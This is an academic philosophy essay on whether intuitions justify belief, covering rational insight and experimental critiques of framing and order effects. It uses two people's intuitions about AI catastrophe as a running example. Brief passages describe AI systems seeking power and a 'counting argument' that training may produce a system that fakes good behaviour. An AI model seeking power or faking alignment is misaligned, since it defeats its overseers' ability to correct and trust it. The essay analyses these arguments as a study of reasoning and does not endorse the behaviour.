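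Chudnoff answers the suspicion that Albert has simply inferred this by distinguishing two ways of reflecting on a claim. A person can look for other claims that support it, which leads to an inference, or get clearer about the things the claim is about, which leads to an intuition. He thinks people can feel the difference. In his review of the essays Tucker collected, Chudnoff suggests restricting phenomenal conservatism accordingly, so that a seeming justifies a claim on its own only if the person also seems to be in contact with what makes the claim true. Otherwise, the claim's justification would depend partly on background information.

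Here too, it is hard to explain how thought reaches its objects. Awareness of a thing seems to require that the experience depend on it, but an abstract object such as circularity does not cause anything. Chudnoff answers that the dependence is not causal, as Bengson explains in a review of Chudnoff's 2013 book *Intuition*. The abstract object is instead part of the form that unifies the thoughts and imaginings that make up the intuition. Bengson thinks this answer shows that the problem is not a refutation. Witmer doubts that such a link amounts to an awareness that could ground knowledge, and supports this doubt with a parallel case.

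Bengson objects that the account leaves out many states that philosophers ordinarily call intuitions. For example, an act may just seem wrong to someone who has no sense of what makes it wrong. He suspects that an intuition justifies a claim simply by presenting it as true, and that awareness of a truth-maker is unnecessary. If he is right, Chudnoff's view becomes more like Huemer's and loses its explanation of why a claim that merely pops into someone's head deserves less trust than Albert's.

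### Insight as a competence

Sosa doubts that the experience can do this at all. *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions*, a 2007 Harvard seminar handout, sets out his view that an intuition is a conscious attraction to assent that arises simply from considering and understanding a claim. Such an attraction may be stronger than it should be, for instance because someone grew up with a superstition. Sosa therefore counts an intuition as *rational* only when the attraction comes from a competence. A competence is a disposition to tell true claims from false ones, by understanding alone, within some set of similar claims that are each necessarily true or necessarily false. Someone with this competence gets most of the claims right in normal conditions.

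A simple example is that one and one make two. Sosa requires reliability, not perfection, because he thinks people can be justified in believing something false, as paradoxes show. It seems obvious that taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but repeating the step leads to the absurd result that a single grain is a heap. Sosa would say that a person taken in by this is misled by how human minds generally work and may still be justified. But someone who hastily reasons "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is careless and not justified.

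On this account, insight and blind prejudice may feel the same to the person who has them. Sosa replies that perception and memory also have misleading counterparts, and that nobody demands an inner mark that separates the real from the false in every case. This is a good defense of the claim that people can have insight, but it doesn't help a person tell whether a particular conviction is an insight, which Sosa treats as a separate question. It is also hard to decide which claims belong in the set, since the same person may be reliable about small numbers but not about infinite ones. The handout records no successful solution. In *Virtuous intuitions*, Boghossian (2009) asks whether understanding can play the role Sosa gives it, but agrees that intuitions need not be "quasi-perceptual glimpses" of what is possible and necessary.

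### Why a forecast is different

Neither AI catastrophe nor its absence is necessary, so Ana's intuition resembles the expectation that an undermined house will fall, which Bealer does not count as a rational intuition. Her case is also close to Chudnoff's example of the smile. When she thinks about companies building systems they do not understand, she seems at most to be aware of evidence that a catastrophe is coming. She cannot be aware of the events that would make her belief true, because they lie in the future. Ben, who thinks of all the failed predictions of doom, is also aware only of evidence.

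Sosa is slightly more permissive. He grants that people have intuitions about contingent matters and, according to the handout, has no deep reason not to call them rational intuitions. An experienced nurse may well have a competence for spotting sick infants, but she acquired it by working with infants, and understanding the word "sepsis" would not have been enough to give it to her.

Ana could instead say that her intuition concerns how strongly the present evidence supports catastrophe. Some philosophers think that such relations of support hold necessarily. John Maynard Keynes believed that people could perceive at least some of them, but Frank Ramsey replied that he could not. Even if Keynes was right, the relation Ana needs connects a large, untidy body of evidence with an unprecedented event. Bealer thinks intuition can be trusted for elementary claims, and a claim about this relation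 is far from elementary. Ben could also claim to perceive a different relation.

### Which steps insight could reach

Arguments about AI catastrophe mix a priori and empirical steps, and insight might reach some of them even if it cannot reach the conclusion.

The clearest case of rational insight is the rule that a conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts. Every way for two things to both happen is a way for the first to happen, so the first cannot be less probable than both together. Anyone who follows this reasoning sees why the rule is true. The same rule limited Ana's argument from two premises, and it applies equally to Ben's if his argument requires people to notice the danger, agree to stop and succeed in stopping.

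The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently is also a candidate for rational insight. Nick Bostrom, who called it the orthogonality thesis, illustrated it with an extremely capable system whose only aim is to make paper clips. The idea of being good at reaching goals doesn't seem to settle which goals they are. But "intelligence" may be like "multigon". Someone who takes the word to include good judgment about what is worth pursuing will find the paper-clip maker less than fully intelligent, and a philosopher who thinks that anyone who truly understood what is good would pursue it may deny that such a system is possible. Both sides can agree that a system that is merely very good at getting results could have such an aim, but this possibility doesn't imply anything about which goals engineers will actually produce.

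The claim that most goals make power useful is harder to classify. Reflection can show that money, computing power and continued operation would help with a great many aims, and researchers have proved versions of the claim for idealised agents in simple models. There are exceptions, such as the aim of having as little influence as possible, so whether the claim holds for "most" goals depends on how one counts them. Whether power is useful also depends on an agent's surroundings. If people reliably switched off any system that reached for power, reaching for it would usually be a poor strategy. Insight might establish that power would be useful to certain kinds of agents in certain surroundings, but observation would be needed to show whether real systems and their surroundings fit that description.

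Whether training will produce such goals is an empirical question. On Bealer's account, someone who fully understands the word "water" can work out that *if* water here is H₂O, then a liquid elsewhere that looks the same but has a different composition is not water, but they cannot learn by reflection that water is H₂O. Similarly, someone can work out what a power-seeking system would do and still have to examine trained systems to learn whether those systems seek power.

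The "counting argument" is that many more possible goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour during training than would lead it to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a faker. Perhaps a person could establish the count by thought alone, but the conclusion also requires that training tends to select goals roughly in proportion to their number, which is a claim about how a particular physical process works.

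Ben's case has steps of the same kind. "A machine is only a tool" can feel like a truth about the meaning of "machine". If it is true by definition, he cannot infer from it whether the systems companies build will remain tools in that sense. If it is a prediction, he needs evidence for it.

### The complaint about armchair reasoning

Some empiricists object that the case for catastrophe rests on armchair reasoning. They appeal to David Hume's view that knowledge of causes comes from experience, and point out that nobody has experience of machines far more capable than people. In their view, no one can yet put a meaningful probability on catastrophe, and effort should go into experiments on real systems.

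One reply is that the complaint does not specify how much experience is enough. Almost any forecast combines observation with theory, and a good simulation can be more accurate than a poor experiment. The complaint also does not support Ben, because evidence too thin for a high estimate is also too thin for a confidently low one. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that later evidence will justify a credence of at least 5 per cent in catastrophe. If he expects to respond rationally to that evidence, his credence now should be at least 0.1 × 0.05, or half a per cent. Moreover, some of the missing evidence could come only from building more powerful systems, which is what worries Ana. These replies seem to rebut the claim that armchair reasoning is worthless, but they do not supply the missing evidence about training.

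The central intuition may be much older than the technology. Gross (2025), in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, reprints a chapter by the novelist George Eliot in which a character named Theophrastus imagines machines that draw correct conclusions, repair themselves and eventually reproduce. He says natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field." His friend Trost answers that machines are extensions of human limbs and would cease if people did.

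A reader commenting on *AI Doomerism in 1879* argues that if Victorians could anticipate the core of the case for AI doom, the details of modern machine learning cannot be what persuades people today. People may instead be persuaded by a more general distrust of artificial minds. The commenter is challenging the belief that catastrophe is *probable*, since showing that it is possible takes little evidence.

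Another reader replies that Leonardo da Vinci thought flying machines were possible without understanding aerodynamics, and that this did not make the Wright brothers' confidence any less technical. An old and simple argument can suggest a hypothesis, and later findings can raise or lower its probability. The same reader adds that the suggestion applies equally to the opposite view, because people in the nineteenth century could also have said that machines are tools and tools always obey, which is nearly what Trost says.

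An intuition's age is therefore no objection to it. But the commenter is right that what Victorians could have worked out by reflection is far from enough to show that catastrophe is likely. When Theophrastus protests that his supposition follows logically from its premises, Trost asks, "Whose premises?" Insight can confirm that the conclusion follows, but whether the premises about what machines will become are true depends on facts that neither man had. If Ana's or Ben's credence would have been the same in 1879, it does not rest on anything people have since learned about how AI systems work.

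## The experimental critics: intuitions that vary with irrelevant factors

Huemer and the defenders of rational insight ask what an intuition gives the person who has it reason to believe. Experimental philosophers put the same case to groups of people from different backgrounds, or describe it in different words or a different order, and compare the answers. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students from different cultures disagreed about whether the person in a well-known example had knowledge. Later researchers could not reproduce that result, but many others in the field have been reproduced, and the critics' argument does not depend on any single study.

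### The argument and its premises

*How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* describes a "Core Argument" found in most of the critics' work. The argument, without its implications for the practice of philosophy, is as follows.

1. Intuitions vary with truth-irrelevant factors.
2. A source that varies with truth-irrelevant factors is unreliable.
3. An unreliable source does not justify belief.
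4. So intuitions do not justify belief.

A truth-irrelevant factor changes a judgment but has no bearing on whether the judgment is true. The wording of a question can be such a factor. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Demaree-Cotton recounts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014) that people are more likely to approve of diverting the trolley when the question mentions saving the five than when it mentions killing the one. Both versions make it clear that one person dies and five live, so the wording cannot affect which answer is right. Similarly, if catastrophe seemed more likely to Ana just after a question about nuclear war, the order of the questions would have changed her impression without changing the risk.

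The conclusion is too sweeping. *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* points out that people have intuitions about morality, logic, knowledge and possibility, and that different mental processes probably produce them. If moral intuitions draw on emotion and logical ones do not, evidence that moods distort moral intuitions does not count against logical ones. The paper recommends several narrower arguments, each about a kind of intuition that experimenters have found to vary. A critic of Ana and Ben would therefore need evidence about intuitions of risk, because trolley experiments would support the case only indirectly.

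### Machery's three arguments

Edouard Machery developed the argument furthest, in his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. He attacks what he calls the method of cases, in which philosophers imagine a situation, judge what would be true in it, and use that judgment to test a theory.

Machery's first argument, Unreliability, is that judgments about most of the cases experimenters have studied are unreliable, so judgments about most philosophical cases probably are too. He thinks people should suspend judgment on a philosophical case unless they know that it is an exception. In *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, Dixon (2024) sums this up by saying that philosophical cases are "guilty until proven innocent."

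The other two arguments form a dilemma about how to interpret the differing answers. If people who answer differently really disagree and are peers, equally well placed to judge, Machery regards it as dogmatic for philosophers to stick to their own answer. If people are instead using a word such as "knowledge" for different things, they don't disagree, but philosophers are parochial if they study what they themselves mean by the word without showing that it matters more than what others mean.

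Ana and Ben face the same dilemma. If they mean the same thing by "catastrophe" and "likely", each has a peer who disagrees. If Ana is thinking of a permanent loss of human control and Ben only of extinction, their intuitions may both be correct, but they still have to settle which event they should discuss.

Machery supports the step from studied to unstudied cases by explaining why judgment fails. Rival theories usually agree about everyday situations, so philosophers have to invent strange ones to tell the theories apart. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, list the three features of such cases that Machery finds disturbing. A case may be unusual, so that people have no practice judging it in ordinary life. It may be atypical, separating properties that normally occur together. Or people may be unable to keep its incidental details from influencing their judgment.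 Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions, is unusual. It is also atypical, because in real life pleasure often comes from actually achieving something.

Machery trusts everyday judgments, and his conclusions concern what is possible or necessary, not what will happen. But his explanation fits judgments about AI catastrophe fairly well. Nobody has had practice in making them. An AI system could be far more capable than people without having human motives, though capability and human motives go together in everyone we have met. Story details such as whether the machine has a face may also affect how dangerous it seems. This applies as much to Ben, who finds the danger far-fetched, as to Ana.

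Hawke and Schoonen reply that a strange case can consist of ordinary parts. In their main example, Paul phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a woman with his wife's name. She is someone else, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. Most people in each of 23 countries said that Paul does not *know* that his wife is in hospital. The coincidence is rare, but people can easily see that news about a different woman gives Paul no information about his wife. Hawke and Schoonen recommend judging the parts of such a case separately and then combining the results.

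This works for AI catastrophe up to a point. Ana can rely on ordinary experience to claim that companies in a race cut corners, and Ben can rely on it to claim that people usually react to dangers they can see. But both also need a view about how a system more capable than its overseers would behave, and ordinary experience helps much less with that.

### A defeater for intuitions

The critics do not have to deny phenomenal conservatism, Huemer's principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a default that gives way to grounds for doubt. Evidence that a kind of intuition varies with factors irrelevant to the truth can be an undercutting defeater, because a person with such an intuition might easily have had the opposite one for reasons unconnected with the truth.

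To argue in this way, critics must change their third premise, because Huemer holds that only evidence of unreliability, not unreliability itself, removes justification, as the case of Susan the brain in a vat illustrates. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's version of the argument, which Demaree-Cotton examines, comes close to allowing for this. He holds that moral intuitions need independent support if people form them in circumstances where they are unreliable and ought to know this.

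The amended argument implies that Ana's intuition may give her more justification if she has never heard of the experiments than if she has read about them. This is slightly odd, but undercutting defeaters normally work this way, as they did for the visitor who learned about the factory's red lamps.

Defenders of rational insight can also answer that people filling in a questionnaire may have no insight into the case at all. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, objects that people can rarely tell whether their answer expresses a genuine intuition. If so, philosophers cannot be sure that their own answers do. Sosa's account has a similar problem, because he requires a competence, and someone whose verdict changes with the order of the questions has some reason to doubt they have it.

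### How much error a shift implies

A source can vary a little and still be right most of the time, so the second premise also needs amending. Suppose researchers ask two large, similar groups a yes-or-no question with one right answer, but word it differently for each group. If 90 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second answer yes, at least 20 per cent of people would change their answer if they got the other wording. Each of those people must be wrong under one of the two wordings, so at least 10 per cent of answers are wrong, averaged over both wordings.

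The totals give a tighter estimate. If the right answer is yes, 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second are wrong, an average of 20 per cent. If the right answer is no, the average is 80 per cent. So at least 20 per cent of the answers are wrong. In general, if *x* and *y* are the shares who answer yes, the average share of wrong answers is 1 − (*x* + *y*)/2 if the right answer is yes and (*x* + *y*)/2 if it is no. The smaller of these is the minimum share of wrong answers.

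Suppose instead that 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second say yes. The shift is again 20 points, but half the answers are wrong whichever answer is right, which is no better than chance. Hawke and Schoonen explain that Machery therefore looks at how evenly the combined answers divide as well as at the size of the shift. If 52 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other said yes, the wording would hardly matter, but half the answers would still be wrong.

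Demaree-Cotton estimates from a range of studies of moral judgment that, on average, a person had about an 80 per cent chance of giving the same answer if the question were framed differently. She suggests that this is reliable enough for initial, defeasible justification. Her figure shows that framing effects alone do not establish a high rate of error. But it measures only how stable the answers are, and a shift of 20 points is compatible with anything from 10 to 90 per cent of them being wrong.

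The shift may also understate how many people the wording affects. If the wording moves ten people from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the totals stay the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects just by comparing different groups. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) add in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that such effects would be a problem for moral judgments even if they changed only a minority of them. One reason to agree is that people outside a laboratory seldom know which frames are affecting them, so they cannot easily tell whether their own judgments are in that minority.

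Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that framing can also change how strong an intuition is. This matters for a phenomenal conservative even if nobody's verdict changes, because stronger seemings give more justification. It also matters for forecasts. If one wording led Ben to put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and another led him to say 1 per cent, he would call it unlikely both times, but his estimates would differ fivefold.

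### Order effects as learning

Some variation may be reasonable. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two kinds of order effect. In an *updating effect*, people judge a case differently because of what they read before it. In a *genuine ordering effect*, people who read the same material end up with different judgments because they read it in a different order.

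Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect is not in itself suspicious, since the earlier material may be relevant. Suppose a survey asks two groups how likely an AI catastrophe is, but first asks one of them whether engineers could always switch off a dangerous AI system. If that group gives higher estimates, the first question may have reminded them of a difficulty they had overlooked. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask everyone both questions, in different orders, and compare their opinions at the end.

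Horne and Livengood think the evidence for genuine ordering effects is weak, but there is some. In a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman that Demaree-Cotton includes, philosophers read a series of moral dilemmas and then judged a general principle about killing. Of those who read the dilemmas in one order, 62 per cent endorsed the principle, compared with 46 per cent of those who read them in the other order.

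Updating isn't entirely reassuring either. If a single question about off-switches greatly changed how likely catastrophe seemed to Ana, her earlier impression had left out something important that she could have thought of. She would be right to change her mind, but she should also wonder what else she has overlooked. The reply also applies only to order effects, and doesn't explain why people's answers change when the same question is worded differently.

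### Whether the argument condemns perception too

Horne and Livengood also argue that if genuine ordering effects made a source unreliable, people would have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and careful deliberation, because order affects all of them. Sosa similarly thinks that the flaws experimenters have found in intuition are not much worse than those of eyesight. Timothy Williamson doubts that intuition is a separate faculty that could be rejected on its own. On his view, people use the same abilities to judge whether Paul knows where his wife is as they do to judge whether a neighbour knows where her keys are. Experiments that discredit the first judgment would therefore seem to discredit the second as well.

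Weinberg tries to avoid this result by conceding that every source makes mistakes and asking whether people can detect and correct them. He calls a source *hopeful* if they can. According to Seeger's *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy*, Weinberg looks for four things in a source: whether other sources confirm its results, whether those results agree with each other, whether people can tell where it stops being trustworthy, and whether they understand how it works. Perception does well by these standards. For example, someone who sees a glass of wine can also touch and smell it. Weinberg thinks that intuitions about far-fetched cases do badly, and that people should not trust a "hopeless" source even if it happens to be reliable.

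Seeger replies that the first of these standards faces a dilemma. If only direct confirmation counts, logical intuitions fail too, because no other source could confirm that a claim implies its own double negation, and Weinberg needs logic for his own argument. If indirect confirmation also counts, such as successful use in science, logical intuitions pass, but so may many philosophical intuitions. Courts, for example, rely on intuitions about causation and responsibility.

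Seeger's dilemma is a serious problem for a general attack on philosophical intuition, but it helps Ana and Ben less. Their intuitions about catastrophe have no direct confirmation, and nobody has used them successfully elsewhere, as scientists have used logic. Any confirmation would have to come from forecasts of other events. Horvath judges the sceptical reply inconclusive, partly because it is hard to separate ordinary cases from outlandish ones without being arbitrary. That is not much of a problem here, since an unprecedented catastrophe is clearly not an ordinary case.

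Some opponents say that the argument also defeats itself. Dixon contends that Machery's principles about unreliable judgments are either claims about what must be so, which Machery says philosophers cannot know, or conclusions from the kind of case he rejects. In a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Strohminger raises a similar worry about Machery's judgment that philosophers and other people are peers. A critic of intuitions about risk needs only an everyday judgment about familiar things, such as that a kitchen scale is a poor guide to weight if its reading depends on the colour of the bowl.

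### Philosophers who rely on arguments

Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. They examine the texts in which famous cases appear and find that the writers argue for their verdicts. Williamson, too, doubts that "intuition" is a useful name for what philosophers rely on. As Ichikawa (2015) observes in *Intuitive Evidence and Experimental Philosophy*, a discipline that gives an unreliable source a central role is in trouble, so it matters a great deal whether philosophy gives intuitions that role. Machery answers that his arguments do not misdescribe how philosophers use cases. He himself rejects a special faculty of intuition, and he targets the judgments philosophers make about cases, whatever one calls them.

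Horvath sides with Deutsch and Cappelen. He also recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions, because other people can examine an argument more easily than an intuition.

If Ana's view of AI rested entirely on an argument, evidence that bare impressions of risk vary would not refute it. A critic would have to find a false premise or a bad inference. The same is true of Ben. But the premises need support too. If Ana believes that people could not control a much more capable system only because it seems obvious, the evidence about variation applies to that premise.

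Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that whether intuitions are good enough as evidence depends on what people infer from them. For example, suppose an argument needs five independent premises all to be true. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is 0.59. If a change of wording lowers each to 0.7, that probability falls to 0.17. But if any one of the premises would be enough, the same change hardly matters, because the probability that at least one is true stays above 0.99. Arguments for catastrophe often need several things to go wrong, and arguments against it often need several safeguards to work, so small distortions can add up in either case.

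AI researchers' expertise may not protect them from such distortions. Horvath distinguishes general expertise in a subject from skill at judging unusual cases intuitively, and concludes from the evidence that the second is largely a myth among philosophers. Researchers who understand how AI systems work can certainly give better-informed arguments about them, but their knowledge of today's systems does not settle whether an unprecedented catastrophe *seems* likely to them only when it is likely.

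Ana and Ben cannot use this reply to defend everything they believe, because both admit that their reasons do not account for how strongly they feel. If Ana's arguments alone support a credence of 0.2 but her credence is 0.6, the evidence about intuitions bears only on the difference between the two. The same is true for Ben if his arguments support 0.1 and his credence is 0.02.

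## How much intuitions vary with culture, order and wording

Larger variation does more damage to intuitions as evidence. Philosophers can usually ignore a change of wording that alters the judgments of two people in a hundred, but not one that affects forty. Of the many effects researchers have measured, several famous early ones disappeared when other people repeated the experiments with larger samples, others shrank, and a few are very large. Almost all concern judgments about knowledge, language and morality, so they apply to Ana's and Ben's intuitions about AI only by analogy.

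### Culture and knowledge

In a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, someone has a justified true belief that does not seem to be knowledge. One example is Paul, who was right by coincidence that his wife was in hospital. *Gettier Was Framed!* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2018) also uses the case of Wanda, who correctly concludes that it is 4:15 from a station clock that stopped at 4:15 two days ago. Nearly all philosophers deny that Paul's and Wanda's beliefs are knowledge.

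In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave students a Gettier case about a car. Most of those with Western backgrounds gave the usual philosophical verdict that the person in the story did not know, while most of those with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds said that the person did. Kim and Yuan later repeated the experiment with 140 participants and found no cultural difference, and Seyedsayamdost could not reproduce the difference either. Even Stich's own later work with Machery found the usual verdict in four very different countries.

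That later work also shows that a difference in language can easily look like a difference in intuition. Machery and colleagues analysed answers from 350 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. When asked simply whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital, 85 per cent of the Brazilians, 78 per cent of the Japanese and 73 per cent of the Americans said that he did not, compared with only 36 per cent of the Indians. The participants also had to choose between saying that Paul knew and saying that he felt as if he knew but did not actually know. On this question, 88 per cent of the Indians said that he did not know, compared with 86 to 96 per cent in the other countries. Machery and colleagues suspect that the usual Bengali word for knowing does not always distinguish it from believing. If so, a researcher who had asked only the simple question would have mistaken a difference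 in the meaning of a verb for a large cultural difference in intuitions about knowledge.

### Culture and names

A second early finding has held up better. In 2004, Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich gave 71 Western and Asian participants a story based on one by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the story, the only thing John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. But a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The researchers asked participants whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it.

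Most philosophers say that John is talking about the thief. This is the causal-historical answer, according to which a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses that led to John's. The descriptivist answer is that he is talking about Schmidt, because a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker believes about its bearer. The Western participants in 2004 were divided, while a strong majority of the Asian participants gave the descriptivist answer.

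In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) reanalysed data that van Dongen and colleagues had collected from this study and its successors. In the later studies, Asian participants were also divided almost evenly. When Knobe combined all the stories about names that researchers have used, 56 per cent of Western answers and 45 per cent of Asian answers were causal-historical. The difference is real but only 11 points, and some stories show no significant difference or one in the opposite direction. The Gödel story may be unusual because it is also about someone taking credit for another man's work, which people in different cultures may react to differently.

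The division within each culture is more worrying than the difference between cultures. If there is one right answer about names, roughly half of these answers are wrong, whichever it is. Knobe finds the same pattern in a large international study of free will by Hannikainen and colleagues, who described a universe in which everything is fully determined and asked whether a person in it could have free will. Overall, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world. So people's judgments can split the same way everywhere and still be no better than chance. If surveys showed that people in every country were divided about AI catastrophe in the same proportions, that would not be a reason to trust either Ana's side or Ben's.

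### The dispute over how stable intuitions are

Knobe first argued in 2019 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly robust across groups, citing 30 studies with a total of 12,696 participants. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), Stich and Machery accuse him of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that report differences associated with culture, native language, gender, age, personality, religion or style of thinking. Even without the three largest, which are enormous, these studies have more than 93,000 participants. Stich and Machery say they began the list in a couple of afternoons and stopped at 100.

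Knobe answers in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that one study can show both a difference and a surprising similarity. His clearest example involves children. Adults, rather oddly, are more inclined to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally if it was harmful than if it was helpful. Leslie and colleagues told young children about Andy, who brings home a frog and does not care whether this upsets his friend Janine or makes her happy. Most three-year-olds could not follow this, and said that Andy did care just after hearing that he did not. But the four-year-olds who could follow it answered like adults, and said more often that Andy acted intentionally when the frog upset Janine than when it made her happy.

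The list of 100 studies gives Knobe's answer some support. It includes a paper with 8,778 participants whose title describes moral judgments as robust across gender, education, politics and religion. Kim and Yuan's paper, which reports no cultural difference in the Gettier case about the car, is on the list because of something in a footnote. With thousands of participants, a difference of a few points can easily be statistically significant, and the list does not give effect sizes. Stich and Machery explain that researchers do not always calculate them, and that Machery's book reports many. The list is therefore good evidence that differences between groups are common, but on its own it gives little indication of how large they are.

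Stich and Machery have a better point about replication. All the failed replications that Knobe cited in 2019 concern findings from just two papers, which were openly provocative and so attracted people who wanted to check them. As far as Stich and Machery know, nobody has published an attempt to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe relies on. This seems too strong for the developmental work, since Knobe cites three later studies that reproduced the result in children. Still, philosophers know much more about a few famous cases than about the rest.

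Both sides agree that some intuitions are related to personality or style of thinking, which many of the 100 studies examine. One measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is 10. In Hannikainen's data, 42 per cent of those with the lowest score said that free will is impossible in a determined universe, compared with 63 per cent of those with the highest. Knobe suggests that such a finding may help to show which of two intuitions deserves more trust. A similar study of Ana's and Ben's intuitions might therefore favour one of them, though it would have to show that the trait it measured goes with better judgment about risk.

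Professional philosophers' intuitions also differ from other people's. Stich and Machery describe two experiments in which Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman asked academics and non-academics whether characters in short stories had knowledge. The first experiment presented a Gettier case to 950 professors, 75 of them philosophers, and 224 non-academics. The philosophers' answers differed dramatically from those of both the other professors and the public, and a second experiment with a different kind of case gave a similar result. Starmans and Friedman think that philosophical training may create an echo chamber. The people who study AI risk and the people who build AI products are also fairly small professional groups, and each could have acquired intuitions that outsiders do not share.

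Even if Knobe is right about philosophical intuitions, his conclusion may not extend to intuitions about AI. He says that judgments outside philosophy are less stable. De Freitas and colleagues asked people in several countries both to describe themselves and to judge a thought experiment about the self. Westerners described themselves as more independent than other participants did, but answers to the thought experiment were much the same everywhere. Knobe tentatively suggests that culture most influences judgments about subjects people discuss openly, and few cultures discuss thought experiments. People do discuss the dangers of technology. If he is right, we should expect intuitions about AI catastrophe to vary more from place to place than intuitions about Paul and Wanda do.

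### The order of the cases

The best-known experiment on order used the philosopher Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case. A surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He doesn't know about the device and never checks a thermometer. The question is whether he knows that it is 104 degrees when he correctly thinks so.

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) described a man who, because of a change to his brain that he is unaware of, is always right about the temperature. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that he knows the temperature. They agreed more if they had just read about someone who clearly didn't know something, and less if they had just read about someone who clearly did. This looks like an ordinary contrast effect.

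The statistical evidence was weak, however. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Knobe points out that the main results had p-values of 0.048, 0.043 and 0.054, and that results this close to 0.05 often fail to replicate. Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and found no significant effect. He and his colleagues then repeated it with 1,626 participants, and the average ratings were again almost the same whichever story came first. People still disagreed about Truetemp, and many were unsure, but their uncertainty did not depend on what they had just read.

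Order does affect judgments about runaway trolleys. In the *switch* case, the agent can divert the trolley, while in the *footbridge* case, the agent can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Lanteri and colleagues found that 94 per cent of people approved of diverting the trolley if they judged that case first, but only 78 per cent did if they had already judged the footbridge case. Several other teams have found the same effect. By the calculation used earlier for two groups, at least 14 per cent of these answers must be wrong, assuming that the question has a right answer. This does weaken the intuitions as evidence, but most people could still be right.

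The effect is also narrow. Judging the switch case first has little or no influence on judgments about the footbridge. Wiegmann and Waldmann suggest that people who consider the switch case on its own think mainly about the five who will be saved. In the footbridge case, they suggest, people have to think about the person who dies, because killing him is what saves the others, and they then also think about the person on the side track when they turn to the switch case. This explanation implies that order should have no effect in a case where an agent pushes three people out of the trolley's way and thereby causes one death, since the rescue and the death are not on separate causal paths. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this case and found no effect. If they are right, order matters when an earlier case draws attention to something people would otherwise neglect, which is not always bad.

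### Disgust and other surroundings

Psychologists once reported that handwashing and taste could change moral judgments too. In one experiment, participants watched a disgusting film scene, and those who then washed their hands judged wrongdoing less severely. The effect was large, about 0.85 standard deviations, but it was only 0.01 when other researchers repeated the experiment. A study of 57 people found much harsher moral judgments after a bitter drink than after a sweet one, but a replication with 1,137 people found practically no difference.

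Landy and Goodwin combined 51 experiments, with 5,102 participants, on how disgust affects moral judgment. Some participants sat at filthy desks, and others listened to people vomiting. The average effect on their judgments was 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. These findings should make us slower to dismiss someone's moral judgment because of a passing feeling unrelated to its subject. They do not concern feelings about the subject itself, such as Ana's dread of what AI might do.

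### The wording of the question

Experiments that change the text of a question have replicated much more often than those that change the surroundings in which it is asked. Knobe reports that one project replicated about 90 per cent of the experimental philosophy studies it tested, most of which vary the wording of a case.

The most famous example is the "Asian disease" problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group reads that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second carries a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The two descriptions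 are equivalent, and the expected number of survivors is 200 under either programme. But most people choose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, gave versions of this problem to philosophers and to 921 academics from other subjects. Among the non-philosophers, 83 per cent chose the gamble when the question mentioned deaths, and 43 per cent chose it when the question mentioned people saved. So at least 40 per cent of them would have chosen differently if they had read the other description. A person can reasonably prefer either programme, so there may be no wrong answer, but a preference that depends on which description one reads is hard to defend.

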